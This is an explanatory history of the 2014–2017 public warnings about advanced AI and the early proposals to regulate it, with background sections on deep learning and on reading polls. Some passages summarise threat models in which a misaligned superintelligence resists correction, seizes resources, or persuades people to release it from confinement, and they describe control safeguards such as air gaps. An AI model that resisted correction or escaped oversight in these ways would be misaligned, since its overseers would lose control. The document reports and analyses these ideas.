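# Early public warnings about AI risk and the growth of support for AI regulation, 2014 to 2026

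## What was AI in 2014, and how is public support for a law measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds programs for tasks that require intelligence when people do them, such as recognizing a face, translating a letter or playing chess. In 2014 and 2015, a few scientists and businessmen, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, warned publicly that a far more advanced AI could endanger humanity, and some of them wanted governments to regulate it. Most experts and officials rejected the idea, and newspapers often illustrated it with killer robots from films. In polls, however, a large majority of Americans already favored national rules on AI in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT appeared.

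### AI around 2014

Much of the progress of those years came from deep learning, a way of training neural networks. A neural network is a program with many layers of simple arithmetic units, whose connections carry adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers show it labeled examples, measure how wrong its answers are, and have the computer adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network can tell cats from dogs without anyone having written a rule for doing so.

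The clearest record of the change comes from ImageNet, a yearly contest in which research teams trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and then tested them on new ones. A program had five guesses per picture and failed only if all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' own account, reports that the winner failed on 28.2% of pictures in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network with 60 million parameters that failed on 16.4%, while the runner-up, which used older methods, failed on 26.2%. Most teams switched to deep networks within a year, and the 2014 winner failed on 6.7%.

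Two people who took the same test had error rates of 5.1% and 12.0%. In February 2015 Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), to their knowledge the first published result to beat the better human score. They said this did not mean that their program saw better than people in general. People lost points on tasks such as telling apart 120 kinds of dog, or because they did not know that a category existed. The program failed on about half of the pictures of letter openers. By 2017 the winning error rate had fallen to 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organizers retired that part of the contest.

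In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the company DeepMind taught networks to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a reward. Each network received the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels, and estimated the future score for each possible joystick action. At first it moved at random. As training went on, it chose the highest-rated action more and more often, while the training procedure kept replaying stored moves to correct the estimates. After ten million frames, the networks beat all earlier programs on six of seven games and a human expert on three, without being told the rules. The same training method worked for different games, but a network trained on Pong was useless at Breakout. Some Atari games took years longer to master, and *Learning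 to Play* (2026) dates success across a set of 57 to 2020.

In daily life, many people encountered AI as a voice assistant. Apple had put Siri on its phones in 2011, and Amazon released the Echo, a speaker that answers spoken questions, in November 2014. Google showed a small self-driving prototype without a steering wheel in May 2014, but nobody could buy one. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) lists speech recognition, autonomous vehicles, image classification and machine translation as successes in "component tasks". These successes were limited to particular tasks, and nobody had a system that could take up an unfamiliar job from a short explanation. Researchers call this broader ability artificial general intelligence, and in 2014 nobody knew how to build it.

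### The argument about superintelligence

Researchers at a few small institutes were already asking what would happen if somebody did. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the oldest of these in 2000. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley, and in 2013 it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute since 2005. Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists Hawking and Musk among the centre's advisers. In March 2014 the cosmologist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others started the Future of Life Institute. All four institutes worked on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These researchers could point to the laboratory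 results as a reason AI had become urgent. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* cites deep learning and the rapid gains in image and speech recognition, where progress had long been very slow.

In July 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), separates two claims in its core argument. The first is that intelligence, which Bostrom defines as skill at reaching goals, can be combined at almost any level with almost any goal; an agent as clever as Einstein might want only to count blades of grass. The second is that staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, getting smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources all help an agent reach its goal, whatever that goal is. Together, the claims imply that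 a superintelligent system could be dangerous without being malicious. If its makers mistakenly give it misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what they intended, it has reason to resist correction and take resources that people need, because both help it reach the goals it has. Brundage compares it to a genie that grants a wish exactly as spoken. In an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, an AI ordered to keep people "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

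Bostrom was more tentative about timing. He thought human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, but might come considerably sooner or much later. He worried about how fast AI would improve after that. In his account, the rate of improvement is the effort put into it divided by the difficulty of further gains, and once an AI does its own AI research, the effort grows along with its intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson replied that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills, so no single project could plausibly outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who worked through Bostrom's book, found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between funding for a technology and its later progress. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, suspected that AI research might reach a limit set by growing complexity, perhaps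 the same one that limits brains. If they are right, people would have more warning and more chances to repair a badly chosen goal, but none of their objections shows that a very capable system would have good goals to begin with.

Newspaper columnists more often pointed out how little AI could do at the time. Brundage thinks they missed the point, because Bostrom's case for early research rests on the difficulty of the safety problem and holds even if powerful systems are decades away. Brundage's own complaint is that Bostrom proposed that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but gave little practical guidance on which technologies to target or how to do so.

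### Kinds of regulation

AI regulation means binding rules on building or using AI, and these rules vary widely in how much they demand. The lightest kind requires only disclosure. Since 2019, California has forbidden companies to pass off a bot as a person to sell something, and a clear notice is enough to comply. A testing rule makes the developer check a product for dangers before release. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute organized in March 2026, calls for such tests on consumer AI products. Licensing goes further because an official can refuse permission. The operator of an American nuclear power plant needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a government could also require companies to get a license to train very large AI systems.

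A proposal for a dedicated agency specifies who would make the rules but leaves open what they would be. The usual model is an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which has its own engineers and inspectors. A ban forbids an activity, either outright or until stated conditions are met. An open letter in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it.

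A person can want notices on chatbots but oppose licenses for their makers. A legislator therefore learns little from a figure for "support for regulation" without knowing which of these measures the pollster described.

### How to read a poll

Pollsters often question only a thousand or two people to estimate what more than 250 million American adults think. The reliability of the estimate depends a lot on how those people came into the sample. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, while in an opt-in sample people sign themselves up, often for a small payment. Pollsters weight both kinds, counting some answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and education. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, advises against reporting a margin of error for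 an opt-in poll in *A Journalist’s Guide to Understanding Polls & Surveys*. Opt-in polls also attract people who click through without reading or lie about who they are. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) describes attempts to remove such people from a November 2024 survey. Trap questions improved the data somewhat, but matching respondents to voter files did not reduce the error.

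For a probability sample, the margin of error measures how far a poll's result is likely to be from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. With n respondents it is roughly 1/√n, as Franklin (2002) shows in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, which comes to 5 percentage points for 400 people and 3 points for 1,111. If a poll with a 3-point margin finds 58% in favor of something, the true figure is probably between 55% and 61%, because a range calculated this way contains the true figure 95 times in 100. Going from 1,000 people to 2,000 reduces the margin by only about a point, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). Subgroups have larger margins than the full sample, such as 6.9 points for 200 Hispanic respondents within a poll of 1,000. The published margin is also usually too small, according to AAPOR's *Building Trust Through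 More Realistic Expectations*. One reason is that weighting widens the margin, and not every pollster allows for that.

To say that opinion has moved, one has to compare two polls, and then both margins count. The rule is:

margin for the change = √(m₁² + m₂²)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the margins of the two polls. The margins are squared because the errors of two independent samples partly cancel, so statisticians add the variances of the samples, and each margin is a fixed multiple of the square root of a variance. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing American Community Survey (ACS) Estimates Using Margins of Error* gives a test that divides the observed difference by √(m₁² + m₂²). If the result is greater than 1, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

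If two polls each have a 3-point margin, the margin for the change between them is about 4.2 points. A rise in support from 60% to 64% could therefore be luck, while a rise to 66% probably is not. Franklin gives the example of President George W. Bush's approval, which fell from 36% to 32% between two polls of about 1,000 adults in early 2007. Each poll had a margin of 3.1 points, so the rule gives 4.4 for the change. A more precise calculation from the actual percentages gives 4.15, so the 4-point fall is still just within the margin. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* accepts steady movement across a series of polls as evidence of a real trend, even when each change is within the margin.

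These calculations account only for chance in who gets sampled. A question's wording can also change the answers. In January 2003, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Earlier questions can matter too. In December 2008, 88% of respondents were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country if they had just rated President Bush, compared with 78% if they had not.

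The best evidence that opinion changed comes from a repeated question, which a pollster asks again later in the same words and preferably in a similar place in the questionnaire. But a change in survey method can also shift the results. Pew moved its American surveys from telephone to an online panel between about 2014 and 2020, and some trends jumped for that reason alone, including some on questions where people on the telephone had volunteered a "don't know". This is a problem for measuring opinion on AI, because many people may have had no view at the start.

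The format of a question can also affect the answers. Some respondents agree with whatever statement they hear, so a pollster who asks whether people agree that the government should regulate AI will tend to get too high a figure. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, measured this tendency, called acquiescence bias, by giving random groups opposite versions of the same claim, such as that Pope Francis had or had not endorsed Donald Trump. Without the bias, as many people would accept the first version as reject the second. The gap was about 12 points on a poor online panel and 5 on a better one. Pew says less educated people are more prone to the bias, but Cruz and colleagues found no link with education on the better panel.

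Their claims were true-or-false items about election news, so the figures do not transfer directly to opinions about a law, but they do suggest an error large enough to matter. If the bias stays constant, it inflates measured support but has little effect on comparisons between two surveys that ask the same question. The usual remedy is a forced choice, in which respondents pick between opposed statements, such as that the government should regulate AI more strictly or that stricter rules would do more harm than good.

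Whoever pays for a poll may have an interest in the result. *Covering Polls*, a handbook for journalists, warns that a sponsor with definite views may influence the wording, timing, question order and choice of respondents. The National Press Foundation's *After 2016 Surprises, Some Tips on Interpreting Polls* cites a poll for an oil industry group, with the headline that 71% of South Carolina voters favored offshore oil and gas development. AI polls call for the same caution because campaigners and companies both commission them. Sponsorship alone does not make a result false, and readers who have the full questionnaire can judge for themselves.

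Even a fair poll on a law doesn't measure how much people care about it. A large majority may favor a law that hardly anyone would change their vote over. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and it is hard to measure for much the same reasons as support. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. When given a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy. Without a list, only 35% named it, and 43% gave an answer that was not on the list. An issue that people think of only when someone reads it out can seem far more important in a poll that lists it than in one that lets people answer in their own words.

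## Who warned the public in 2014 and 2015, and what did they say?

Six warnings about advanced AI reached a wide public between April 2014 and January 2015: a newspaper article by four scientists, a tweet by Elon Musk and an answer he gave at a conference, a BBC interview with Stephen Hawking, an open letter from AI researchers, and a short Reddit comment by Bill Gates. Only Musk, in his conference answer, called for regulation, and he did so tentatively. The article and the letter called mainly for research, and the other three called only for attention to the risk.

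### An article that opened with a film

In April 2014, the Huffington Post published an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. The British newspaper The Independent ran a version on May 1, *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), which began with *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas. The scientists wrote that the film made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that doing so might turn out to be the worst mistake in history.

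They cited self-driving cars, Siri and the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as early results of a race backed by unprecedented investment. In The Independent they then sorted the dangers by how soon each might come. Armies were already considering autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Later, AI might bring great wealth and great disruption to the economy. Further off, machines with superhuman intelligence might repeatedly improve their own design, a possibility Irving Good had described in 1965. They argued that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all.

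The four argued that such machines are possible because no law of physics stops matter from computing better than a human brain does. They also argued that people should prepare. If a superior alien civilization sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, nobody would answer "we'll leave the lights on", yet humanity was treating AI more or less that way. The physics argument is hard to dispute, but it gives no date. The alien comparison relies on the assumptions that the machines will arrive within a few decades and that they will have purposes of their own. Bostrom argued for the second assumption in his book, which came out two months later.

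The authors complained that little serious research went on outside the four existential-risk institutes, and they urged everyone to ask what they could do now. The University of Cambridge (2014) announced the article on its website and described it as a call for more research. According to the same notice, Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all advised CSER, one of the four institutes. The only rule the article mentioned was a treaty against autonomous weapons. The authors noted that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had advocated such a treaty, but did not ask for it themselves.

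### Musk before MIT

Musk's first remarks about AI that year were half joking. The website Emerj later collected his statements from the original recordings and posts. The earliest is a video of April 12, 2014, in which he and the investor Steve Jurvetson joked about a SpaceX data center named Cyberdyne Systems, after the company that creates the hostile network Skynet in the *Terminator* films. On June 17 he told the business channel CNBC that he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, to keep an eye on the technology, because some possible outcomes were scary. When the hosts asked what could be done, he said he did not know. One of them asked, half in jest, whether people could escape the robots by going to Mars. Entis writes in *Elon Musk* that Musk took the question seriously and replied that the AI would chase them there "pretty quickly".

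On August 2, 2014, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another tweet he hoped that humanity was not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In both tweets he urged caution but proposed no policy.

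At a Vanity Fair conference on October 6, Musk gave an example of what he feared. He suggested that a superintelligent system told to get rid of spam email might decide that the best way was to get rid of humans. This is an example of Bostrom's problem of misaligned goals. But Emerj dates the first big burst of press coverage to October 24, when Musk talked about a demon in answer to a question.

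### The answer at MIT

Musk spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on October 24, the last day of a three-day symposium for the aeronautics department's hundredth anniversary. He and the head of the department, Jaime Peraire, talked mainly about rockets. MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* covers his plan to land a booster on a floating platform and his hopes for a colony on Mars, but doesn't mention AI. According to Vice's *Elon Musk*, an audience member asked about AI in the final moments, after questions about mining the moon and private astronaut corps. The person asked whether Musk planned to enter the field, what he thought of it, and whether it was anywhere near ready.

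Musk replied that people should be very careful with AI, which he guessed was "probably" the biggest existential threat. He was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight ...", to keep people from doing "something very foolish". He said that with AI "we're summoning the demon", and compared it to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but turns out to be wrong. The audience laughed. When the questioner brought up HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Musk called it a puppy dog by comparison.

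Musk's proposal for regulation was vague. He named no agency and no activity he wanted to restrict, and "oversight" could mean anything from an office that collects reports to a board that refuses licenses. He also hedged three times in one sentence, with "increasingly inclined", "some" and "maybe". He made a much firmer demand in a 2017 speech to American state governors.

### How the answer changed in the retelling

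Several newsrooms misquoted Musk's sentence about oversight. The Register's *UNCHAINING DEMONS which might DESTROY HUMANITY* quotes him as saying "Increasingly scientists think there should be some regulatory oversight", which attributes his own opinion to scientists.

Transcripts made from the recording leave little doubt that Musk said "I'm increasingly inclined to think". The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* includes those words, prints both the question and his answer, and cites the video at 1 hour, 7 minutes and 20 seconds. Salon's *We’re summoning the demon* (2014) has the same wording and notes where the audience laughed. Both credit TechCrunch, so they may not be independent. But Live Science's *Elon Musk* also has "increasingly inclined to think", though its text differs slightly from theirs elsewhere, and its reporter, Miriam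 Kramer, was due to attend the symposium. Emerj's writer, who checked the video, also has "inclined to think".

"Inclined to think" and "scientists think" sound alike, so a hurried typist could easily have confused them. The faulty text has other oddities, such as "guess like" and "Didn't work out". These also appear in a news story on the website of Oxford University's Oxford Martin School, *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, which suggests that several outlets copied a single transcript. It probably came from the Washington Post, which covered the answer before MIT's video went online. Entis credits the Post for her account, as does Kedmey (2014) in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, and both quote the demon passage in the faulty form.

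The mistake changed who was asking for regulation. Entis wrote that Musk had mentioned an "increasing popular opinion among scientists" in favor of oversight. Musk, a businessman, had given only his own tentative opinion, and the best-known scientists to speak up that year had asked for research. A reader of the faulty version would have thought that regulation already had growing support among scientists.

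Even reporters who avoided this error tended to drop the hedges. Salon introduced its accurate transcript by saying that Musk had "strongly suggested" strict regulations. Kedmey wrote in TIME that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework, and Vice wrote that he had called for a regulatory body. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* said that he had called on governments to begin regulating, and misidentified the interviewer as MIT's president, Rafael Reif. By December the BBC was reporting that Musk had warned that AI "is" the biggest existential threat, leaving out his "if I had to guess" and "probably".

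### Hawking on the BBC

Earlier in 2014, Hawking had told the comedian John Oliver on American television that AI could be a real danger "in the not-too-distant future". His better-known warning came on December 2. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he was responding to a question about his new speech system, which he used because he had motor neurone disease. Intel had built the system with help from the company SwiftKey, whose software learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next.

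Hawking said that such primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, but that "full artificial intelligence", meaning AI able to match or surpass people, "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The May article had made the same self-improvement argument, but it had also covered AI's benefits and nearer dangers and called for research. Hawking did not explain why a system that had overtaken people would harm them, and he did not call for research or rules or suggest any other response.

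The BBC balanced Hawking with Rollo Carpenter, the maker of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time". But Carpenter also thought that full AI would come within a few decades, and he granted that nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or destroy them. The two men therefore disagreed less than the story's layout implied. Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, compared Hawking's scenario to the *Terminator* films, a comparison that does not appear in the BBC's account of the interview.

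### The open letter of January 2015

The following month, AI researchers spoke up as a group after a meeting that was not public knowledge at the time. The Future of Life Institute had brought them together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in Puerto Rico from January 2 to 5, 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no journalists were present, and participants could not repeat what anyone had said without that person's permission. Nine of the eleven people on the scientific committee worked in AI, among them Russell, the three founders of DeepMind and Peter Norvig of Google. Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Another session covered legislation, though it focused on who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm. According to the program, if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on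 American roads, their makers would get 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks.

The institute released its open letter on January 11. CSER counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signers, including Tom Dietterich, the president of the main association of AI researchers (AAAI), and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures within days, and nearly 7,000 by the time Russell and colleagues reprinted it in the association's magazine. The institute's list of prominent signers now also includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who headed Facebook's AI laboratory at the time. The list stayed open for months, so these three may have signed later.

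The letter is very mild. Russell and colleagues observed that AI was progressing steadily and might help to end disease and poverty, and they recommended more research to make it "robust and beneficial". They summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction" or ask for any law, though they did want research on law, among other subjects. An attached list of research priorities, however, discussed losing control of a superintelligent system, along with nearer problems such as unemployment and liability for self-driving cars.

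The letter's mildness helps explain why so many researchers signed it. Tegmark had circulated it to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people such as Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought that one-sided press coverage was giving the field a bad name. Both groups could sign a request for research. The signatures are therefore good evidence that prominent AI researchers considered safety a proper subject of study in early 2015, but poor evidence that they expected a catastrophe and no evidence that they wanted regulation. The Future of Life Institute's next big letter, in July 2015, called for a ban, but only on offensive autonomous weapons.

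Musk signed, and a few days later he gave the institute $10 million for a research program on keeping AI beneficial, according to its newsletter (Future of Life Institute, 2015). In a Reddit question session that month, he said the danger was not immediate but AI safety needed "a lot more work", according to TheBlaze (2015).

### Gates and the months after

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, answered questions on Reddit on January 28. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence*, a user called beastcoin asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be and whether encrypting all internet traffic could protect people from it. Gates answered only the first part, placing himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He wrote that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent,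 which should be good if people managed it well, but that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to worry about. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

Gates did not explain why great intelligence would be dangerous, and he proposed nothing. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) quotes him from an interview a week earlier, saying he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down". In that interview he named two worries: that AI would take over jobs that give people a sense of purpose, and that a stronger AI might come into conflict with human goals. His remarks did not amount to a call for regulation, but within weeks Sam Altman, then the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, made actual proposals for rules.

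At the Boao Forum in China on March 29, Musk shared a stage with Gates and Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu. He compared AI to nuclear energy, which is easy to release and hard to contain, and said that people should put "vastly more effort" into AI safety than into advancing AI, though he insisted that he was not against progress in the field. His public requests in early 2015 were for research, but he may have asked for regulation in private. Fortune (2023) quotes his claim that he used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to encourage AI regulation, and adds that the two had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015. This is Musk's own recollection from eight years later, when regulation had become a popular cause.

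### Why the famous names led the news

AI researchers took part in these warnings from the start. Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, was an author of the first article, and most of the letter's prominent signers were his colleagues. Yet The Independent named only Hawking in its headline and pictured only him. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* listed Hawking and Musk first among the letter's signers.

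Fame accounts for much of this, since millions of people already knew of Hawking and Musk, while few outside computer science had heard of Russell or Dietterich. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* said that when a technological pioneer of Musk's rank worries about AI, "the world listens", and likened him to Tony Stark, the inventor who becomes Iron Man. Musk was also an investor in AI, so he could seem like an insider giving away a secret, and it was surprising for him to ask for regulation. A later magazine profile, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried About The Threat*, called government oversight "anathema to Silicon Valley".

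The researchers also made it harder for the press to cover them. They met behind closed doors and issued a letter with hardly a quotable line, while Musk spoke on a live webcast and Hawking on the BBC. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists a dozen outlets that reported on the letter, but some of them made it sound more alarming than it was. CIO wrote that it addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", although the letter mentioned only "pitfalls".

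Once one famous person had warned about AI, the next warning became easier to report. The BBC cited Musk in its story on Hawking, Gates cited Musk on Reddit, and Engadget presented Gates as the latest to join Musk and Hawking. Emerj's writer complained that most articles about Musk's remarks were really one reporter's account of what another reporter had said. MIT's video of the symposium, which readers could have used to check Musk's words, had far fewer views than many of the articles about it.

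## What regulation did the first advocates ask for?

The early advocates of AI regulation wanted a government agency that would find out what developers were doing and make them take precautions. In 2015 Sam Altman proposed safety conditions for the most capable systems. In 2016 the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a voluntary safety certificate, with heavier liability for companies without one. In 2017 Elon Musk told American governors that every company should have to pause until regulators were satisfied that it was safe to continue. None of the three proposed to ban AI.

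### Why Altman was afraid

Altman had planned a single blog post about what governments should do. After a few people read his drafts, he decided to explain first why anyone should worry, and he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on February 25, 2015. He wrote that the development of "superhuman machine intelligence" (SMI), his term for what Bostrom called superintelligence, was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but much less likely to kill everyone.

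He followed the reasoning of Bostrom, whose book he recommended. He argued that an SMI could kill people without malice, just as people kill bacteria without malice when they wash their hands. He also recalled that when he was a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, programs had often achieved their goals in ways that nobody predicted.

He would not commit to a date. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "go vertical", and that scientists understood human intelligence so poorly that they could be completely off track or "one algorithm away". He said many people agreed SMI would be dangerous but assumed it was impossible or very distant, which he called "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

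### Altman's five points

Altman made his proposals in early March, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*. "The US government, and all other governments, should regulate the development of SMI," he wrote, although he believed that governments often regulate technology too much. He cited SILEX, a privately developed laser process for enriching uranium that the US government had classified, as a precedent for secrecy rules. He wanted a new agency because he thought the government had "broken all trust" with the technology industry over the previous couple of years, presumably through the surveillance programs that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.

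He had two dangers in mind. People might deliberately use machine intelligence to severely disrupt financial markets or air traffic control, or a developer might build an SMI in good faith that then acted unpredictably. He then listed five things that regulation should do.

The first was to observe progress. Regulators would search worldwide for groups that were training such a system or already getting significant help from one. Companies working on SMI would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but could keep their methods secret. This would be a light duty for companies, similar to disclosure. Finding unknown groups would be much harder, and Altman did not explain how an agency would do it.

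The second was to require safeguards. Beyond "a certain checkpoint", developers might have to work only on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to any network. A person might have to approve each round of a program's self-improvement, and outsiders might have to review parts of the code. The air gap would keep a faulty system from spreading, and the approvals would hold self-improvement to a pace that people could follow. But Altman never defined the checkpoint, which would burden harmless software if it came too early and miss the dangerous system's creation if it came too late.

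He doubted the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, since "humans will always be the weak link". He referred to the AI-in-a-box experiments, role-playing games in which one person plays an imprisoned AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. He still thought the safeguards were worth trying. Making them work would take a huge amount of research, almost entirely separate from the work on making AI more capable, and he wanted that research to start at once.

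Altman's third point was that the first SMI's operating rules should forbid it to harm humanity directly or indirectly, require it to detect any other SMI under development but take no further action, and otherwise prevent it from affecting the world. Because it could only detect other SMIs, it would have little commercial use for the company that had paid for it. The rules could also conflict. Altman equated the first with a law from Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which also forbids a robot to let humanity come to harm through inaction. If the system detected another SMI that was dangerous, it would have to break either that law or the rule against acting. Altman conceded that nobody knew how to implement any of this.

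His last two points were that governments should give plenty of research money to groups that complied, especially for safety work, and should develop a longer-term framework for living alongside SMI. In the most optimistic version he could think of, humans and machines would merge. He added that nobody had to figure this out yet.

VentureBeat covered the post the same day and noted that Altman had set no date for the rules. Its reporter described his first point, which was to watch for dangerous projects, as a system for measuring the benefits of machine intelligence. Altman meant the post to start a conversation, and he agreed in advance with the complaint he expected, that his ideas were "not nearly specific enough".

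### Enforcement, rivals and timing

Altman expected much of the enforcement to come through funding. Venture capital firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws, so a project that ignored the rules would struggle to raise money. He thought a lone genius in a garage might still build a superhuman machine intelligence, but that a well-funded group of very smart people was more likely to do it, probably with some American companies involved.

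That last guess was also his answer to people who feared that regulation would hand the lead to another country. He did not think "a little bit of regulation" would overcome American companies' huge head start and concentration of talent. This argument applies only to light rules, and only while American companies are ahead. He also wanted every other government to adopt similar rules, which would reduce the problem, but he did not say how to persuade them.

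He guessed that SMI was "probably still decades away". He suggested that readers who wanted to make their own estimate work out when a computer could simulate the brain, which has 100 trillion synapses and neurons that fire about five times a second, for a total of some 500 trillion signals a second. He did not say when that would be. The estimate also depended on progress in algorithms, and he had been surprised by how well neural networks captioned photographs and played video games. Unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from unlabeled data, was still weak, and he thought it was probably critical.

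Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who now heads Anthropic, one of the main competitors of Altman's company, OpenAI. Altman did not say which ideas, if any, were Amodei's.

Under the 2015 plan, a developer could start work without permission. Altman later asked for more regulation. In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable systems, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. In July 2026 he proposed an American-led international forum to certify countries and companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

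### Musk's private appeals

Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, places Musk's private appeal to President Obama at a one-on-one meeting in May 2015, three months after the two had dinner in San Francisco. "Obama got it," Musk told Isaacson, but Musk realized that the president would not act.

Musk repeated under oath in April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had personally warned Obama about AI, according to VCPost's *Elon Musk Says He Warned Obama About AI Risks* (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer then asked him whether anyone else had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety.

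That December, Obama himself recalled that Musk had been genuinely alarmed in 2015 and had warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity, according to Hindustan Times' *Barack Obama recalls Elon Musk’s early fears about AI* (2026). The two men therefore probably discussed the danger. It is less clear exactly what Musk requested, though International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Warned Barack Obama 11 Years Ago That Unchecked AI Is* (2026) reports that he sought an AI safety agency.

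A message from 2015 gives a better idea of Musk's reasoning at the time. In *Complaint*, his first court filing against OpenAI, Musk (2024) alleges that Altman asked him in March 2015 about drafting an open letter on AI to the US government. In April, according to the filing, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, told Musk he had heard that the letter would call for regulation. Musk replied that good regulation might "accelerate AI in the long term". He presented it as protection for the industry, writing that without the comfort that oversight gives the public, an AI might cause great harm, and people might then have the research banned. A judge dismissed Musk's claims after the 2026 trial, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case concerned OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business, and the court did not have to rule on the message to Hassabis.

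It is uncertain whether the letter was ever published. Musk states in the complaint that it came out on October 28, 2015, with more than eleven thousand signatures, including his own, Hawking's and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's. But in an email to Musk on June 24, Altman had suggested holding "the regulation letter" until the AI laboratory they were planning was under way. Altman would then release it himself, and he was happy to leave Musk's name off. Musk answered "Agree on all". Musk may have confused this draft in the complaint with one of the Future of Life Institute's two open letters of that year, neither of which called for general regulation of AI. The laboratory became OpenAI, which the two men announced in December 2015.

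### Musk before the governors

On July 15, 2017, Musk called for AI regulation more firmly than he had before, at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. Nevada's governor, Brian Sandoval, asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, Musk called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and said that governments had to regulate it before it did harm.

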